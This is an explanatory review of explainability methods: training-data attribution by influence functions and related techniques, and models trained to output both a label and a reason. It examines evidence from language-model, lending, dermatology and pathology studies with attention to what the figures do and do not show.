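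Correcting the mismatch raised the rank correlation with the true effects from 0.43 to 0.83 for GPT-2, a small language model, at a middle learning rate. For a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, the correlation after correction was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but only 0.28 at the highest. Errors grow with the size of each training step and the number of steps that follow, so attribution is least reliable for examples seen early in a long run.

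### Does influence find the right examples?

Researchers often judge a list of influential examples by whether it looks relevant. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) designed a stricter test in *Under the Influence*. They removed all the sentences they could find with a certain property from a training corpus, then trained one language model on the full corpus and another on the rest. If only the full-corpus model learned the property, the removed sentences were presumably responsible, and a good attribution method should rank them highly. The largest models were trained on 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

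Results varied by property. For the pattern that allows "there are few cars" but not "there are all cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property. The figure was at most 51% for certain question forms and for words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation, 35% for facts such as which country a city is in, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, scored 100% on reflexives and matched the best influence method on question forms, but did worse on everything else.

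These figures come from a favourable setting, because Sindlinger and colleagues had pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, that differed only in the property being tested. They ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one. Someone investigating an ordinary output has no such pair, and for reflexives and "anymore" the correct sentence alone was not enough.

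Many of the remaining sentences seemed indirectly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", even though it has no reflexive pronoun. For facts, 66% of the ten highest-ranked Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one of the two names involved, and 19% mentioned both.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested whether such indirect sentences matter. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they set aside the sentences that contained it and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They retrained small language models from scratch without these 60,000 sentences. Accuracy on the pattern fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The drop was larger than in this comparison for all 15 patterns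 in all five models. It was also specific to the pattern, since removing one pattern's indirect evidence reduced accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points.

The shares that Sindlinger and colleagues report probably understate how well influence functions work, since some of the apparent misses may be real causes. But Dai and colleagues removed tens of thousands of sentences at once, so their result supports the ranking as a whole and gives little evidence about whether any one of the top ten sentences had a noticeable effect.

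### Deleting, repeating and rewriting

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested influence rankings during fine-tuning, the later stage in which a language model learns from example requests and responses. They ranked examples by their influence on the model's tendency to decline unanswerable questions, then changed 2.5% of the data and retrained. Across four models, deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Replacing the responses in the same examples strongly changed the behaviour in the intended direction.

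They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests. The table gives scores on two safety benchmarks, where higher means safer. The unchanged model scored 0.792 on WildJailbreak and 0.841 on HarmBench. The influential examples here are those the formula ranked as most helpful for refusing.

| Change to the selected examples | WildJailbreak, influential | WildJailbreak, random | HarmBench, influential | HarmBench, random |
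|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double their weight | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Delete them | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.880 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.334 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of helpful examples slightly lowered the model's scores on both benchmarks, although it should have made the model safer. Deleting them did less harm than deleting random examples, when it should have done more. Rewriting them had the expected effect, but on WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples to discourage refusal did almost as much damage. Rewriting examples to encourage refusal lowered the score on XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses harmless requests, from 0.516 to 0.252.

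This result is a problem for using influence as an explanation, because the formula is meant to predict the effect of changing the examples' weights. Changing the content of the selected examples was a good way to teach the model something new, but that doesn't show that their original content produced the behaviour. Deleting them may have had so little effect because the model had already learned much of the behaviour before fine-tuning, or could learn it from the remaining 97.5% of the examples. Dai and colleagues also deleted about 2.5% of their data, but they trained their model from scratch.

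### Different methods give different lists

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve attribution methods on 35 language models, fine-tuned from seven base models on five datasets. The methods fall into four families, which rely on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, or shared words. Influence functions belong to the gradient family.

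One test used one method's scores to predict which of two training documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods belonged to the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only when one method compared shared words and the other compared text embeddings. Even within the gradient family, the full rankings from influence functions and plain gradient similarity had almost no correlation, although the two methods often agreed on which of two documents ranked higher.

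The study does not show which method is right. But a lender who switched from influence functions to a method from another family that needs less computation would probably list different past applications for the same refusal. The lender should not describe the new list as an estimate of influence.

### Attribution to a concept

A list of training examples for a single output may also reflect the output's incidental details. In an example from *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Kowal and colleagues wanted to know where the violence came from, but influence functions traced the answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food.

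Their method changes only one term of the influence formula, replacing the gradient of the output's loss with the gradient of a concept's activation. The concept is a direction in one of the model's inner layers, which can be identified with a probe, for instance. For the revenge question, the method found groups of examples about conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression, mostly from the harmful part of the training data.

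To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful or wrong, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained, and had another language model rate the retrained model for "evil" on a scale from 0 to 100. On all four datasets, the rating fell more when they ranked examples by concept influence than when they used ordinary influence functions. Training on the full set of insecure code gave a rating of about 1, while training on only its most influential examples gave a rating roughly ten times higher.

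Removing training examples worked here, although it had failed for Luo and colleagues. This is probably because these datasets were built to teach the bad behaviour, so a large share of the examples pushed the model towards it and the rest did little to encourage it.

Concept influence took as long as ordinary influence functions, about 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples. A much simpler method, which measures how strongly each example activates the concept, took 57 seconds. The simpler method sometimes failed completely when the training examples were unlike the behaviour of interest, as with wrong answers to school mathematics problems, but it did best on a real dataset of conversations. A model trained on the 5% of examples it ranked safest followed instructions as well as one trained on the whole dataset, and its evil rating was 0.8 instead of 2.3.

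The investigator has to choose the concept in advance. A lender could ask which applications taught its network to react to unstable income, but if the network relied on postcodes, the answer would not show that.

### Patterning: choosing weights to produce an algorithm

Attribution starts with a trained network and looks for the data behind its behaviour. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, start with the internal structure they want and calculate which data would produce it. Their calculation uses a table χ of susceptibilities. Each entry gives the change in one measure of the network's internal structure when one type of instance gets slightly more weight. For small changes in the weights, dh, the structure changes by

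dμ = χ dh

Patterning inverts this equation. Given a desired change in structure, it finds the smallest change in the weights that should produce it:

dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a version of the inverse that also works when the table isn't square.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one extra unit of weight on type A raises one measure by 2 and another by 0.5, while one extra unit on type B raises them by 0.5 and 2. Raising the first measure by 1.5 and lowering the second by 1.5 then requires one more unit of weight on A and one less on B.

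Wang and Murfet tested this on networks that classify sequences of brackets as correct or incorrect. A sequence is correct if the brackets nest properly, as in (()()). The training data left out sequences such as ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but do not nest. An algorithm that checks nesting and one that only counts brackets therefore both fit the training data perfectly. Accuracy on the omitted sequences shows which algorithm a network has learned. It is close to 1 for networks that check nesting, because they reject these sequences, and close to 0 for networks that only count, because they accept them.

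The experiment measured structure using the local learning coefficient, which is low if many small changes to the parameters leave the loss almost unchanged. According to the theory behind the method, if two algorithms fit the data equally well, training should favour the one with the lower coefficient. This has been proved for Bayesian learning, but Wang and Murfet treat its extension to ordinary training as a hypothesis.

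They measured susceptibilities in 30 networks that covered both algorithms and found two informative types of sequence:

- "Almost nested" sequences would be correct without an extra pair of closing brackets at the end, as in (()))). More weight on these should raise the coefficient of nesting and so favour counting.
- "Almost equal" sequences have nearly equal numbers of brackets, with an extra pair of one kind, and spend more of their length with closing brackets ahead than with opening ones. More weight on these should raise the coefficient of counting and so favour nesting.

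Both algorithms reject all these sequences, so adding them gives the network no direct evidence about which algorithm is right. Wang and Murfet nevertheless shifted the outcome in both directions. They trained 100 new networks on each version of the data:

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
| With extra "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

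With extra "almost nested" sequences, all 100 networks learned to count, as predicted. The coefficient also changed as predicted, rising for nesting and hardly changing for counting. The "almost equal" sequences also shifted the networks in the intended direction. They were meant to do this by making counting less favourable, but instead they lowered the coefficient for both algorithms, especially nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large for an equation that describes small changes.

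Another experiment changed the weights of tokens in a small language model's training text to control a circuit that continues repeated phrases. If "the cat" appeared earlier in a text, the circuit makes the model predict "cat" the next time "the" appears. Giving the relevant tokens a weight of zero almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, and weights of two or four made it form sooner.

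The problem in the bracket experiment could also arise in lending. If nearly everyone with heavy debts in an archive also lives in the same district, a rule about debts and a rule about postcodes may fit it equally well. A lender cannot tell from accuracy on the archive which rule a network has learned, and examples on which the rules agree may still influence which one it learns. Patterning is not yet a practical remedy, because Wang and Murfet needed trained networks that used each algorithm before they could calculate the weights. A lender who already suspects the problem would do better to collect applications on which the two rules disagree.

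### When a list of examples helps a reader

Yeh and colleagues tested how well a list of examples helps developers find wrong labels. They flipped 40% of the labels in a set of car and horse photographs, which reduced a classifier's accuracy to 55%, and simulated a person who checks and corrects labels in a given order. When the photographs were ordered by the size of their representer coefficients, the simulated person found about as many wrong labels as with influence functions, and accuracy after retraining was the highest. An imperfect ranking does little harm in this task because the person can check each label against the photograph, and a ranking saves time if it puts more errors near the top than a random order would.

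A refused applicant cannot check the list in this way. The past applications belong to other people, whose records the lender may be unable to disclose, and the list does not show what the applicant should change. A loan officer with access to the archive can compare the cases but has to guess what they have in common. Kowal and colleagues warn that people see different patterns in influential examples, overlook some, and tend to find what they expect. If five influential refusals all involve heavy debts and the same district, an officer will probably notice the debts but may overlook the district.

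Examples can still help people understand a model. Kowal and colleagues cite Borowski and colleagues (2020), who found that real photographs explained the activity of units in an image network better than artificial images designed for the purpose. This task is narrower than explaining a decision because the photographs only had to show what a unit responds to.

A lender who shows an applicant a list of the past applications that most influenced a refusal should also say how much of the score they account for. This is easy to calculate with representer points. If the five largest contributions to a score of 3.0 add up to 0.2, and the rest comes from thousands of small ones, the refusal reflects a general pattern in the past applications, and listing only five would wrongly suggest that those cases decided it. With influence functions, the lender can retrain the network several times without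 the listed applications, and several times without an equal number of similar applications that are not on the list. If the applicant's score changes by about the same amount in both cases, the list has not identified applications that were especially important to this refusal.

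## Training one classifier to give a label and a reason

When a model's decision is explained by a list of influential applications, a loan officer must still work out what those cases have in common. Joint prediction removes this step because the people who make the original decisions also record their reasons. In the TED framework, each training instance is a triple (x, y, e) of features, label and explanation. The explanation can be a sentence, an image or a video, but Hind and colleagues give each distinct explanation a number, so the model selects from a fixed list and never composes a new reason.

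For a new case, the model has to estimate how probable each combination of label and reason is. Codella, Hind and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Meaningful Explanations*, write this as

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) × p(e | y, x)

Suppose the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.7 for an applicant and, given a refusal, gives the reason "existing debt too high" a probability of 0.5. The pair then has a probability of 0.35. The formula holds for any set of probabilities, and the factors could also go in the other order, with the reason first and then the label given the reason. The formula specifies what the model should output but not how the model computes it.

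### One class for each pair

The simplest way to train a classifier to give both a label and a reason is to treat each pair of label and reason as a separate class. Hind and colleagues illustrate this with eight cancer patients, three treatments and five reasons.

| Patients | Treatment | Reason | New class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 1 | A1 |
| 3 and 4 | A | 2 | A2 |
| 5 and 6 | B | 3 | B3 |
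| 7 | B | 4 | B4 |
| 8 | C | 5 | C5 |

An ordinary classification algorithm now learns five classes instead of three. If it predicts B4 for a new patient, a decoding step splits this into treatment B and reason 4. Three treatments and five reasons allow 15 combinations, but only five occur in the data, so the model can never recommend treatment C for reason 1. The learning algorithm needs no changes if it can handle several classes.

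Splitting each label by reason leaves fewer training instances in each class. Treatment A had four patients, but A1 and A2 have two each, and B4 has one. A lender with two labels and 30 reasons would have at least 30 classes, some of them very rare.

Splitting the labels also creates a trap. Suppose a lender's officers use one reason for approvals and three for refusals, and the classifier gives a new applicant these scores:

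| Class | Score |
|---|---|
| Approve, finances sound | 0.30 |
| Refuse, existing debt too high | 0.25 |
| Refuse, insufficient salary | 0.25 |
| Refuse, insufficient job stability | 0.20 |

The highest-scoring class is an approval, so the decoding step outputs "approve", although the classifier gives refusal a total probability of 0.70. Any label that officers divide among many reasons is at this disadvantage against a label with only one reason. Lenders usually have to explain refusals but seldom approvals, so most of the mistakes would be approvals.

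To fix this, the lender should add up the scores for each label, choose the label with the larger total, and then choose the most probable reason for that label. Here the output would be "refuse", with debt and salary tied as the reason. Each accounts for 0.25/0.70, or about 36%, of the probability of refusal, so showing the applicant either one as the clear reason would be misleading. This method needs a classifier that outputs probabilities. Hind and colleagues also suggest hierarchical classification algorithms, which can make use of A1 and A2 both belonging to A.

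### Two outputs, or nearest neighbours

Codella, Hind and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning*, test two other ways to train the model. One is a neural network whose early layers feed two separate outputs, one for the label and one for the reason. Training minimises

loss_Y + λ × loss_E

where loss_Y is the loss on the labels and loss_E the loss on the reasons. With λ at zero, the network ignores the reasons. With a very large λ, it concentrates on them at the expense of the labels. The label output learns from every refusal at once, whatever the reason, so rare reasons do not leave it short of instances.

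However, the two outputs can contradict each other. With the probabilities in the last example, the label output gives "refuse" 0.70, while the most probable single reason is "finances sound", at 0.30. A network that picks the highest value from each output would refuse the applicant and give sound finances as the reason. The reason output estimates p(e | x), ignoring the chosen label, so the lender has to restrict it to reasons that go with that label.

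The other method predicts from similar past cases. It turns each case into an embedding, the list of numbers that a network's last hidden layer produces (64 numbers in these experiments). For a new case, it finds the k training cases with the closest embeddings and averages their labels and reasons, giving closer cases more weight. Users can also look at these training cases, because they are real.

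An ordinary network may place two refusals close together even if officers gave quite different reasons for them. Codella and colleagues therefore train the embedding on pairs of instances. For instances a and b, the loss is

1 − cos(a, b), if their labels are similar

max(cos(a, b) − m, 0), if their labels are clearly different

The cosine is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The margin m is the cosine above which a pair of unlike instances adds to the loss. With m = 0.25, a pair with a cosine of 0.9 has a loss of 0.1 if the labels are similar and 0.65 if they differ. A second loss treats similar and different reasons in the same way, and training minimises the label loss plus w times the reason loss. The method only requires a way to tell whether two reasons are similar, so the reasons can be ratings on a scale as well as entries in a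 list.

### Reasons that rules wrote

Hind and colleagues could find no ready-made dataset with explanations, so they generated two. In the game of tic-tac-toe, four rules chose the preferred move for each of 4,520 board positions and supplied the reason:

1. If a move wins the game, play it. The reason is "win".
2. Otherwise, stop the opponent from winning on the next turn. The reason is "block".
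3. Otherwise, make two in a row with the third square empty. The reason is "threat".
4. Otherwise, take an empty square, preferring the centre, then a corner. The reason is "empty".

Nine squares and four reasons give 36 classes. A small network with one hidden layer learned from 90% of the positions. It chose the preferred move in 96.5% of the remaining positions when it learned moves alone and in 97.4% when it also learned reasons, a difference of about four positions out of some 450. Hind and colleagues report 96.3% accuracy for the reasons. Codella and colleagues explain in the 2018 version that this figure counts a position only if both the move and the reason were right, so the network chose the right move with a wrong reason about 1% of the time.

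The loan experiment used around 10,000 applications for home-equity credit from FICO's contest. The original label recorded whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. The reasons came from two rules that IBM researchers had entered in the contest:

- With at least 23 accounts in good standing, an applicant is a good risk if their external risk score is at least 70 and they use no more than 63% of their revolving credit.
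- With 22 or fewer such accounts, the score has to be at least 76 and the share of credit no more than 78%.

This gave eight reasons. Two were for good risks, one for each rule. The other six were for bad risks, because an applicant can fail either rule in three ways: a low score, too much credit in use, or both.

The two rules match what borrowers did only 72% of the time. TED requires every label to agree with its reason, so Hind and colleagues changed the labels of the roughly 2,800 applications where the rules disagreed with them. They trained a random forest of 100 trees on the altered data. On new applications, the forest predicted 99.2% of the altered labels correctly when trained without the reasons, and 99.6% of the labels and 99.4% of the reasons when trained with them. The reasons probably helped because they indicated which condition an application had failed.

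The 99% therefore shows that a random forest can recover two short rules from thousands of instances that follow them exactly. It is very weak evidence that the forest can predict repayment. The forest departs from the rules on only 0.4% of applications, so it would match the borrowers' real behaviour about 72% of the time, as the rules do. For a borrower who repaid on time but failed the rules, it would give a reason for a default that never happened. Hind and colleagues acknowledge that the way they generated the data may have inflated the accuracies. A lender who had these two rules would not need the forest, because a person can read the rules and see which condition an applicant fails.

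In both experiments the features completely determine the reason, so neither tests the proposal's more ambitious claim that a model can learn reasons that depend on an officer's judgement, such as "loan information is not trustworthy".

Rules can still be a useful starting point when nobody has annotated an archive. *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (2020) describes a network for detecting payment fraud that learns the decision together with concepts that fraud experts use. The first concept labels came from mapping an older system's rules to those concepts. The design also includes a loop in which people give feedback on the network's explanations, because otherwise the network would keep giving the reasons the old rules implied.

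### Skin lesions, odours and photographs

The other TED experiments use real data, but people had collected most of it for other purposes. One dataset contains 2,600 images of skin lesions with three diagnoses: melanoma (a dangerous cancer), seborrheic keratosis (a harmless growth) and benign nevus (an ordinary mole). A person without medical expertise had sorted the images within each diagnosis into groups of similar-looking images, 47 groups in all. Codella and colleagues used the group as the reason. A group number is closer to "it looks like these other images" than to a dermatologist's reason. Each group also contains only one diagnosis, so the group determines the label.

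The table gives the best label accuracy for each method on 600 test images, and how often the same setting also predicted the right group.

| Method | Diagnosis right | Group right |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on diagnoses only | 70.5% | – |
| Network trained on groups only | 66.3% | 41.1% |
| Network with two outputs | 71.5% | 43.2% |
| Neighbours, embedding from the diagnosis network | 70.0% | 26.0% |
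| Neighbours, embedding from the group network | 69.8% | 43.6% |
| Neighbours, pairwise loss on diagnoses | 71.8% | 16.2% |
| Neighbours, pairwise loss on groups | 73.3% | 33.7% |

These accuracies are low, because about 67% of all the images are benign nevi and a model could score roughly that by always giving that answer. The improvement from 70.5% to 73.3% amounts to 17 test images. About half of that gain came from the pairwise loss and not from the groups, since the same loss on diagnoses alone reached 71.8%.

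The 73.3% is also the highest of 33 results for different values of λ and k, all measured on the test images. With 600 images, the standard error of an accuracy near 70% is almost two percentage points, so some of the results were bound to be high by chance. All six values of k for the best method beat the network trained on diagnoses, which is mildly reassuring, but they used the same embedding, so the six results are not independent. For the network with two outputs, only one of nine values of λ beat the network trained on diagnoses.

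The method with the most accurate diagnoses did not give the most accurate reasons. It got 73.3% of the diagnoses right but named the right group for only a third of the images. One likely cause is that Codella and colleagues left out pairs of images with the same diagnosis but different groups, so training never pushed those images apart. The highest group accuracy, 44.7%, came from a network with two outputs that got only 65.4% of the diagnoses right, fewer than the constant answer would be expected to get.

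The odour data are even smaller, with 476 molecules that 49 people smelled and rated. The label is how pleasant a molecule smells, and the "reasons" are 19 other ratings, such as how sour, musky or burnt it smells. TED suits these data because the features are thousands of chemical measurements that mean nothing to most people. Codella and colleagues divided pleasantness into three levels and tested the models on 69 molecules. A random forest trained on pleasantness alone chose the right level for 36 of them (52.2%). Nearest neighbours in an embedding trained on both pleasantness and the other ratings chose correctly for 45 (65.2%).

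That result depended on using a single neighbour. With two neighbours the same method got 37 molecules right, and with twenty it got 31. Three other settings reached 42, two of them without using the other ratings, so the ratings may account for only three of the nine extra molecules. The best setting was also worse at predicting the rating itself, with an average error of 10.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 8.9 for the random forest and 8.6 for a linear model. The most accurate "reasons" came from an embedding trained only to predict pleasantness. These results give little evidence that teaching the model the reasons helped it, and with 69 test molecules only a large effect would have been visible.

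The 2018 version adds a larger dataset of about 10,000 photographs. Five people had rated each one for beauty and for 11 attributes that professional photographers consider. On 1,000 test photographs, a network trained on beauty alone predicted the correct one of three beauty levels 41.4% of the time, while nearest neighbours in an embedding trained with pairwise losses on both beauty and attributes reached 52.6%. That difference is too large to be due to chance, but the pairwise loss on beauty alone had already reached 51.1%, so most of the gain came from how the embedding was trained and very little from the reasons. The two-output network reached 47.3% with λ at 1,000 but fell to 31.9% at 2,500, so developers who use it need to choose λ carefully on validation data.

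### Computing the label from the reasons

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) studies networks that have to compute the label from the reason, which none of TED's three forms requires. The first part of such a network predicts a set of concepts, such as "bone spur" or "narrow joint space" in a knee x-ray. The second part computes the label from those predictions alone.

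A lender's version might predict two concepts from an application, each between 0 and 1, and then calculate

refusal score = 4 × heavy debts + 3 × unstable income − 3

If the network predicts 0.9 for heavy debts and 0.2 for unstable income, the score is 1.2, which a logistic function turns into a 77% probability of refusal. Suppose the loan officer knows that the applicant has just paid off a large loan, and changes "heavy debts" to 0.1. The score drops to −2, and the probability of refusal falls to 12%. In a TED network with two outputs, changing the predicted reason would not affect the label, because the label output does not use it.

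Such an edit shows how changing a concept affects the model's output, which may differ from the effect of changing it in the world. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a swollen knee can be a good sign of arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's estimate of the swelling can therefore make its arthritis grade more accurate, even though reducing the swelling would not cure the patient.

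A developer can train the two parts in three ways. One is to train them separately, with the annotated concepts as input to the second part. Another is to train the second part on the first part's predictions, so that it adapts to their errors. The third is to train both parts together by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. Training them together lets the network adjust its version of a concept if that improves the label, so the concept may come to mean something slightly different from its name.

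Koh and colleagues compared these with an ordinary network and with a two-output network like TED's. One task was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists had scored. The other was to recognise 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The x-ray figures show the typical error (root mean squared error) on a four-grade scale.

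| Network | Error in x-ray grade | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, labels only | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Two outputs | 0.425 | 16.2% |
| Bottleneck, parts trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Bottleneck, second part trained on predictions | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Bottleneck, parts trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The two-output network made fewer errors than the ordinary one on both tasks. Both datasets are much larger than TED's, so this is better evidence that learning reasons can improve the labels. The bottleneck did at least as well on x-rays, where radiologists use the ten concepts directly to assign the grade. It did worse on birds, presumably because a photograph contains clues to the species that the 112 attributes leave out. A lender would face the same problem if its officers considered something not on the list of concepts.

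The bottleneck also requires more annotation than TED. TED can work with one reason per decision, such as "existing debt too high", while a bottleneck needs a value for every concept in every instance, including concepts that played no part in the decision. For the birds, Koh and colleagues reduced errors in these annotations by majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the concept "black wings", even when the photograph hides its wings. A network may therefore predict this concept correctly by recognising the species instead of the wing colour.

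Koh and colleagues tested whether probes could find the concepts in an ordinary network trained without the annotations. On the birds, the probes got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3.1% to 3.4% for the bottlenecks. The probes also did worse on the x-rays.

When the second part of a bottleneck is a simple sum, a reader can see exactly what each concept contributed. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes a model that correctly labels an image "melanoma" with a confidence score of 0.70. Irregular dark blotches contributed 5.0 to the sum, the absence of uniform light pigmentation 1.03 and a blue-white veil 0.76. The sum explains how the model got from the concepts to "melanoma", but not how it identified the blotches as irregular, since a deep network still does that from the pixels.

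### Reasons from dermatologists and pathologists

Medical researchers have since collected the kind of data the TED experiments lacked. For *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues asked 14 dermatologists to annotate 3,611 images of melanomas and nevi already diagnosed by biopsy. The dermatologists chose characteristics from a fixed list, such as "grey patterns" or "only one pattern and only one colour", and outlined where they saw them in the image. One dermatologist annotated every image, and the others annotated 200 to 300 lesions each. If several dermatologists annotated an image, it received every characteristic any of them had chosen.

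The resulting model is a bottleneck with a very simple second part. A network predicts the characteristics, and the system outputs "melanoma" if it detects at least two that are typical of melanoma. Doctors use similar checklists. Training also includes a second loss that encourages the network to rely on the outlined areas. On 200 test lesions, the system's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on nevi) was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network trained on the diagnoses. With so few lesions the difference means little, but the explanations did not noticeably reduce accuracy. Across eight network designs, including this one, the explaining version did better in six.

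Chanda and colleagues checked the system's reasons against those that 116 clinicians chose in a separate study. They measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared characteristics divided by the total number that the two sides chose. If a clinician and the system each choose two characteristics and have one in common, the overlap is 0.5. The average overlap was 0.27 between the system and a clinician, and 0.28 between two clinicians looking at the same image. By this measure, the system's reasons match a clinician's about as well as another clinician's do, although clinicians evidently agree very little with each other.

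One recurring mistake came directly from the annotations. The reason the system gave most often for nevi was "melanoma simulator", a nevus that resembles a melanoma. One annotator, presumably the dermatologist who annotated every nevus image, had chosen this reason for most of them, and many clinicians in the study disagreed with it. The annotators knew the biopsy results when they chose their reasons, which was meant to keep misdiagnoses out of the data. But "melanoma simulator" makes sense mainly to someone who already knows that the lesion is harmless, so a doctor who is still trying to decide learns almost nothing from it.

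The clinicians diagnosed images without help, then with the system's diagnoses, and finally with its explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the diagnoses and to 73.2% with the explanations, so most of the improvement came from the diagnoses. The explanations raised clinicians' trust in the system by about 17% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%. When the system was wrong, clinicians agreed with it in 63% of cases without explanations and 68% with them. That increase could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the concern that plausible explanations make people more likely to accept wrong answers.

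Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) redesigned the model for a second study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. The first system could learn only from annotated images, which limited how well it worked on new ones. They gave the network two outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for the characteristics. Annotated images train both outputs, while images without annotations train only the diagnosis output. Balanced accuracy was 86.5% on new images from the same sources, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary network. On images from a clinic that contributed no training data, the two networks were practically equal, at 76.9% and 77.1%.

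This change turned the dermatology system from a bottleneck into the two-output form of TED. It can use far more data, but a doctor can no longer assume that the listed characteristics produced the diagnosis. The 2024 system diagnosed melanoma only when it detected at least two melanoma characteristics, whereas the 2025 system could diagnose melanoma for some other reason and still display the characteristic it was most confident about.

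Dermatologists nevertheless did slightly better with the new explanations. In a study with 76 of them, balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the classifier's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the explanation as well, a statistically significant difference. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, so the gain is less than half an extra correct diagnosis per person. They had already diagnosed the same images without explanations, so a second look may have helped some of them. Chanda and colleagues think this probably did not matter much, because studies of radiologists suggest that doctors remember few of the images they have seen.

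Clinicians in other fields also tend to like concept-based explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found six studies that had tested them. In the largest, across six hospitals, clinicians judged explanations about anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in 75% of cases. Ten radiologists reading prostate scans gave poor ratings to heatmaps, which highlight the regions that influenced a model, while seven others responded well to interactive concept-based explanations for the same task. The groups are small, the studies differ in design, and a favourable rating is evidence only that an explanation is plausible.

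For *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025) worked with many more experts, 54 pathologists from ten countries. Pathologists grade how aggressive prostate cancer is by the shape and arrangement of glands in tissue, which they sort into Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5. Each of 1,015 tissue images was annotated by three of the pathologists, who marked areas with explanations such as "poorly formed glands" or "single cells". Every explanation belongs to one Gleason pattern, so a model that predicts the explanation for an area also predicts the pattern, much as A1 implies treatment A in the example of the eight patients.

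At least two of the three pathologists chose the same pattern for 97.5% of the relevant image area, but the same explanation for only 86.4%. Mittmann and colleagues therefore kept all three opinions. If two pathologists marked a spot as "poorly formed glands" and the third as "single cells", the network learned to give these explanations probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. As with the melanoma system, training on explanations did not reduce accuracy. The model trained on explanations located the Gleason patterns with a Dice score of 0.713, compared with 0.691 for direct training on the patterns.

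The model performed poorly on rare explanations. It never gave "comedonecrosis", an area of dead tissue inside a gland, as its most probable explanation, although pathologists need to look for this when they assess risk. Few images contained it, and most of the area marked as comedonecrosis was marked by only one of the three pathologists. The model usually gave another explanation from the same Gleason pattern instead, so the grade would often be right while the explanation left out the most worrying feature. The eight-patient example had the same problem with small classes, but here it could affect treatment.

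Recent work continues to combine expert concepts with diagnoses. *DermoGPT* (2026) trains a dermatology language model to describe a lesion, reason about it and diagnose it as separate tasks, and rewards consistency between them. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) includes a network that predicts seven expert-annotated criteria with a mean AUC of 0.849.

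Expert annotations can also be wrong in a consistent way. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) examined SkinCon, a widely used set of skin disease photographs that dermatologists annotated with descriptive concepts. Among patients with the same disease, the odds that an image was annotated with "erythema", or redness, were only 0.17 times as high for dark skin as for light skin. If annotators marked redness in half the images of light skin, they would mark it in about 15% of the images of dark skin. Redness is harder to see on dark skin in a photograph, so annotators probably missed it, but a comparison with other dermatologists' descriptions was too small to confirm this.

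A concept model trained on these annotations repeated the pattern on new images, with an odds ratio of 0.25, although it was never given the patients' skin type. Three automatic methods for finding wrong labels detected possible omissions less well than a simple baseline that used only how often annotators marked redness for each disease. Two of the methods look for annotations that conflict with the model's predictions, and this model had probably learned to reproduce many of the omissions. The third measures how much evidence the model has for its prediction, regardless of whether the annotation matches it. Letting a doctor correct the predicted concepts may not help either, because a doctor who sees only the photograph can miss the redness for the same reason the annotators did.

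## What joint training assumes about annotated explanations

A model trained on annotated explanations learns to repeat what the annotators wrote, as the missed redness on dark skin shows. A lender that adopts TED therefore makes several assumptions about its loan officers' reasons. It must be possible to list the reasons, and each decision must have one right reason that agrees with the label. The officers must know why they decided as they did and record it at the time. Applicants must understand the wording. Every application needs a reason, and collecting the reasons must not cost too much.

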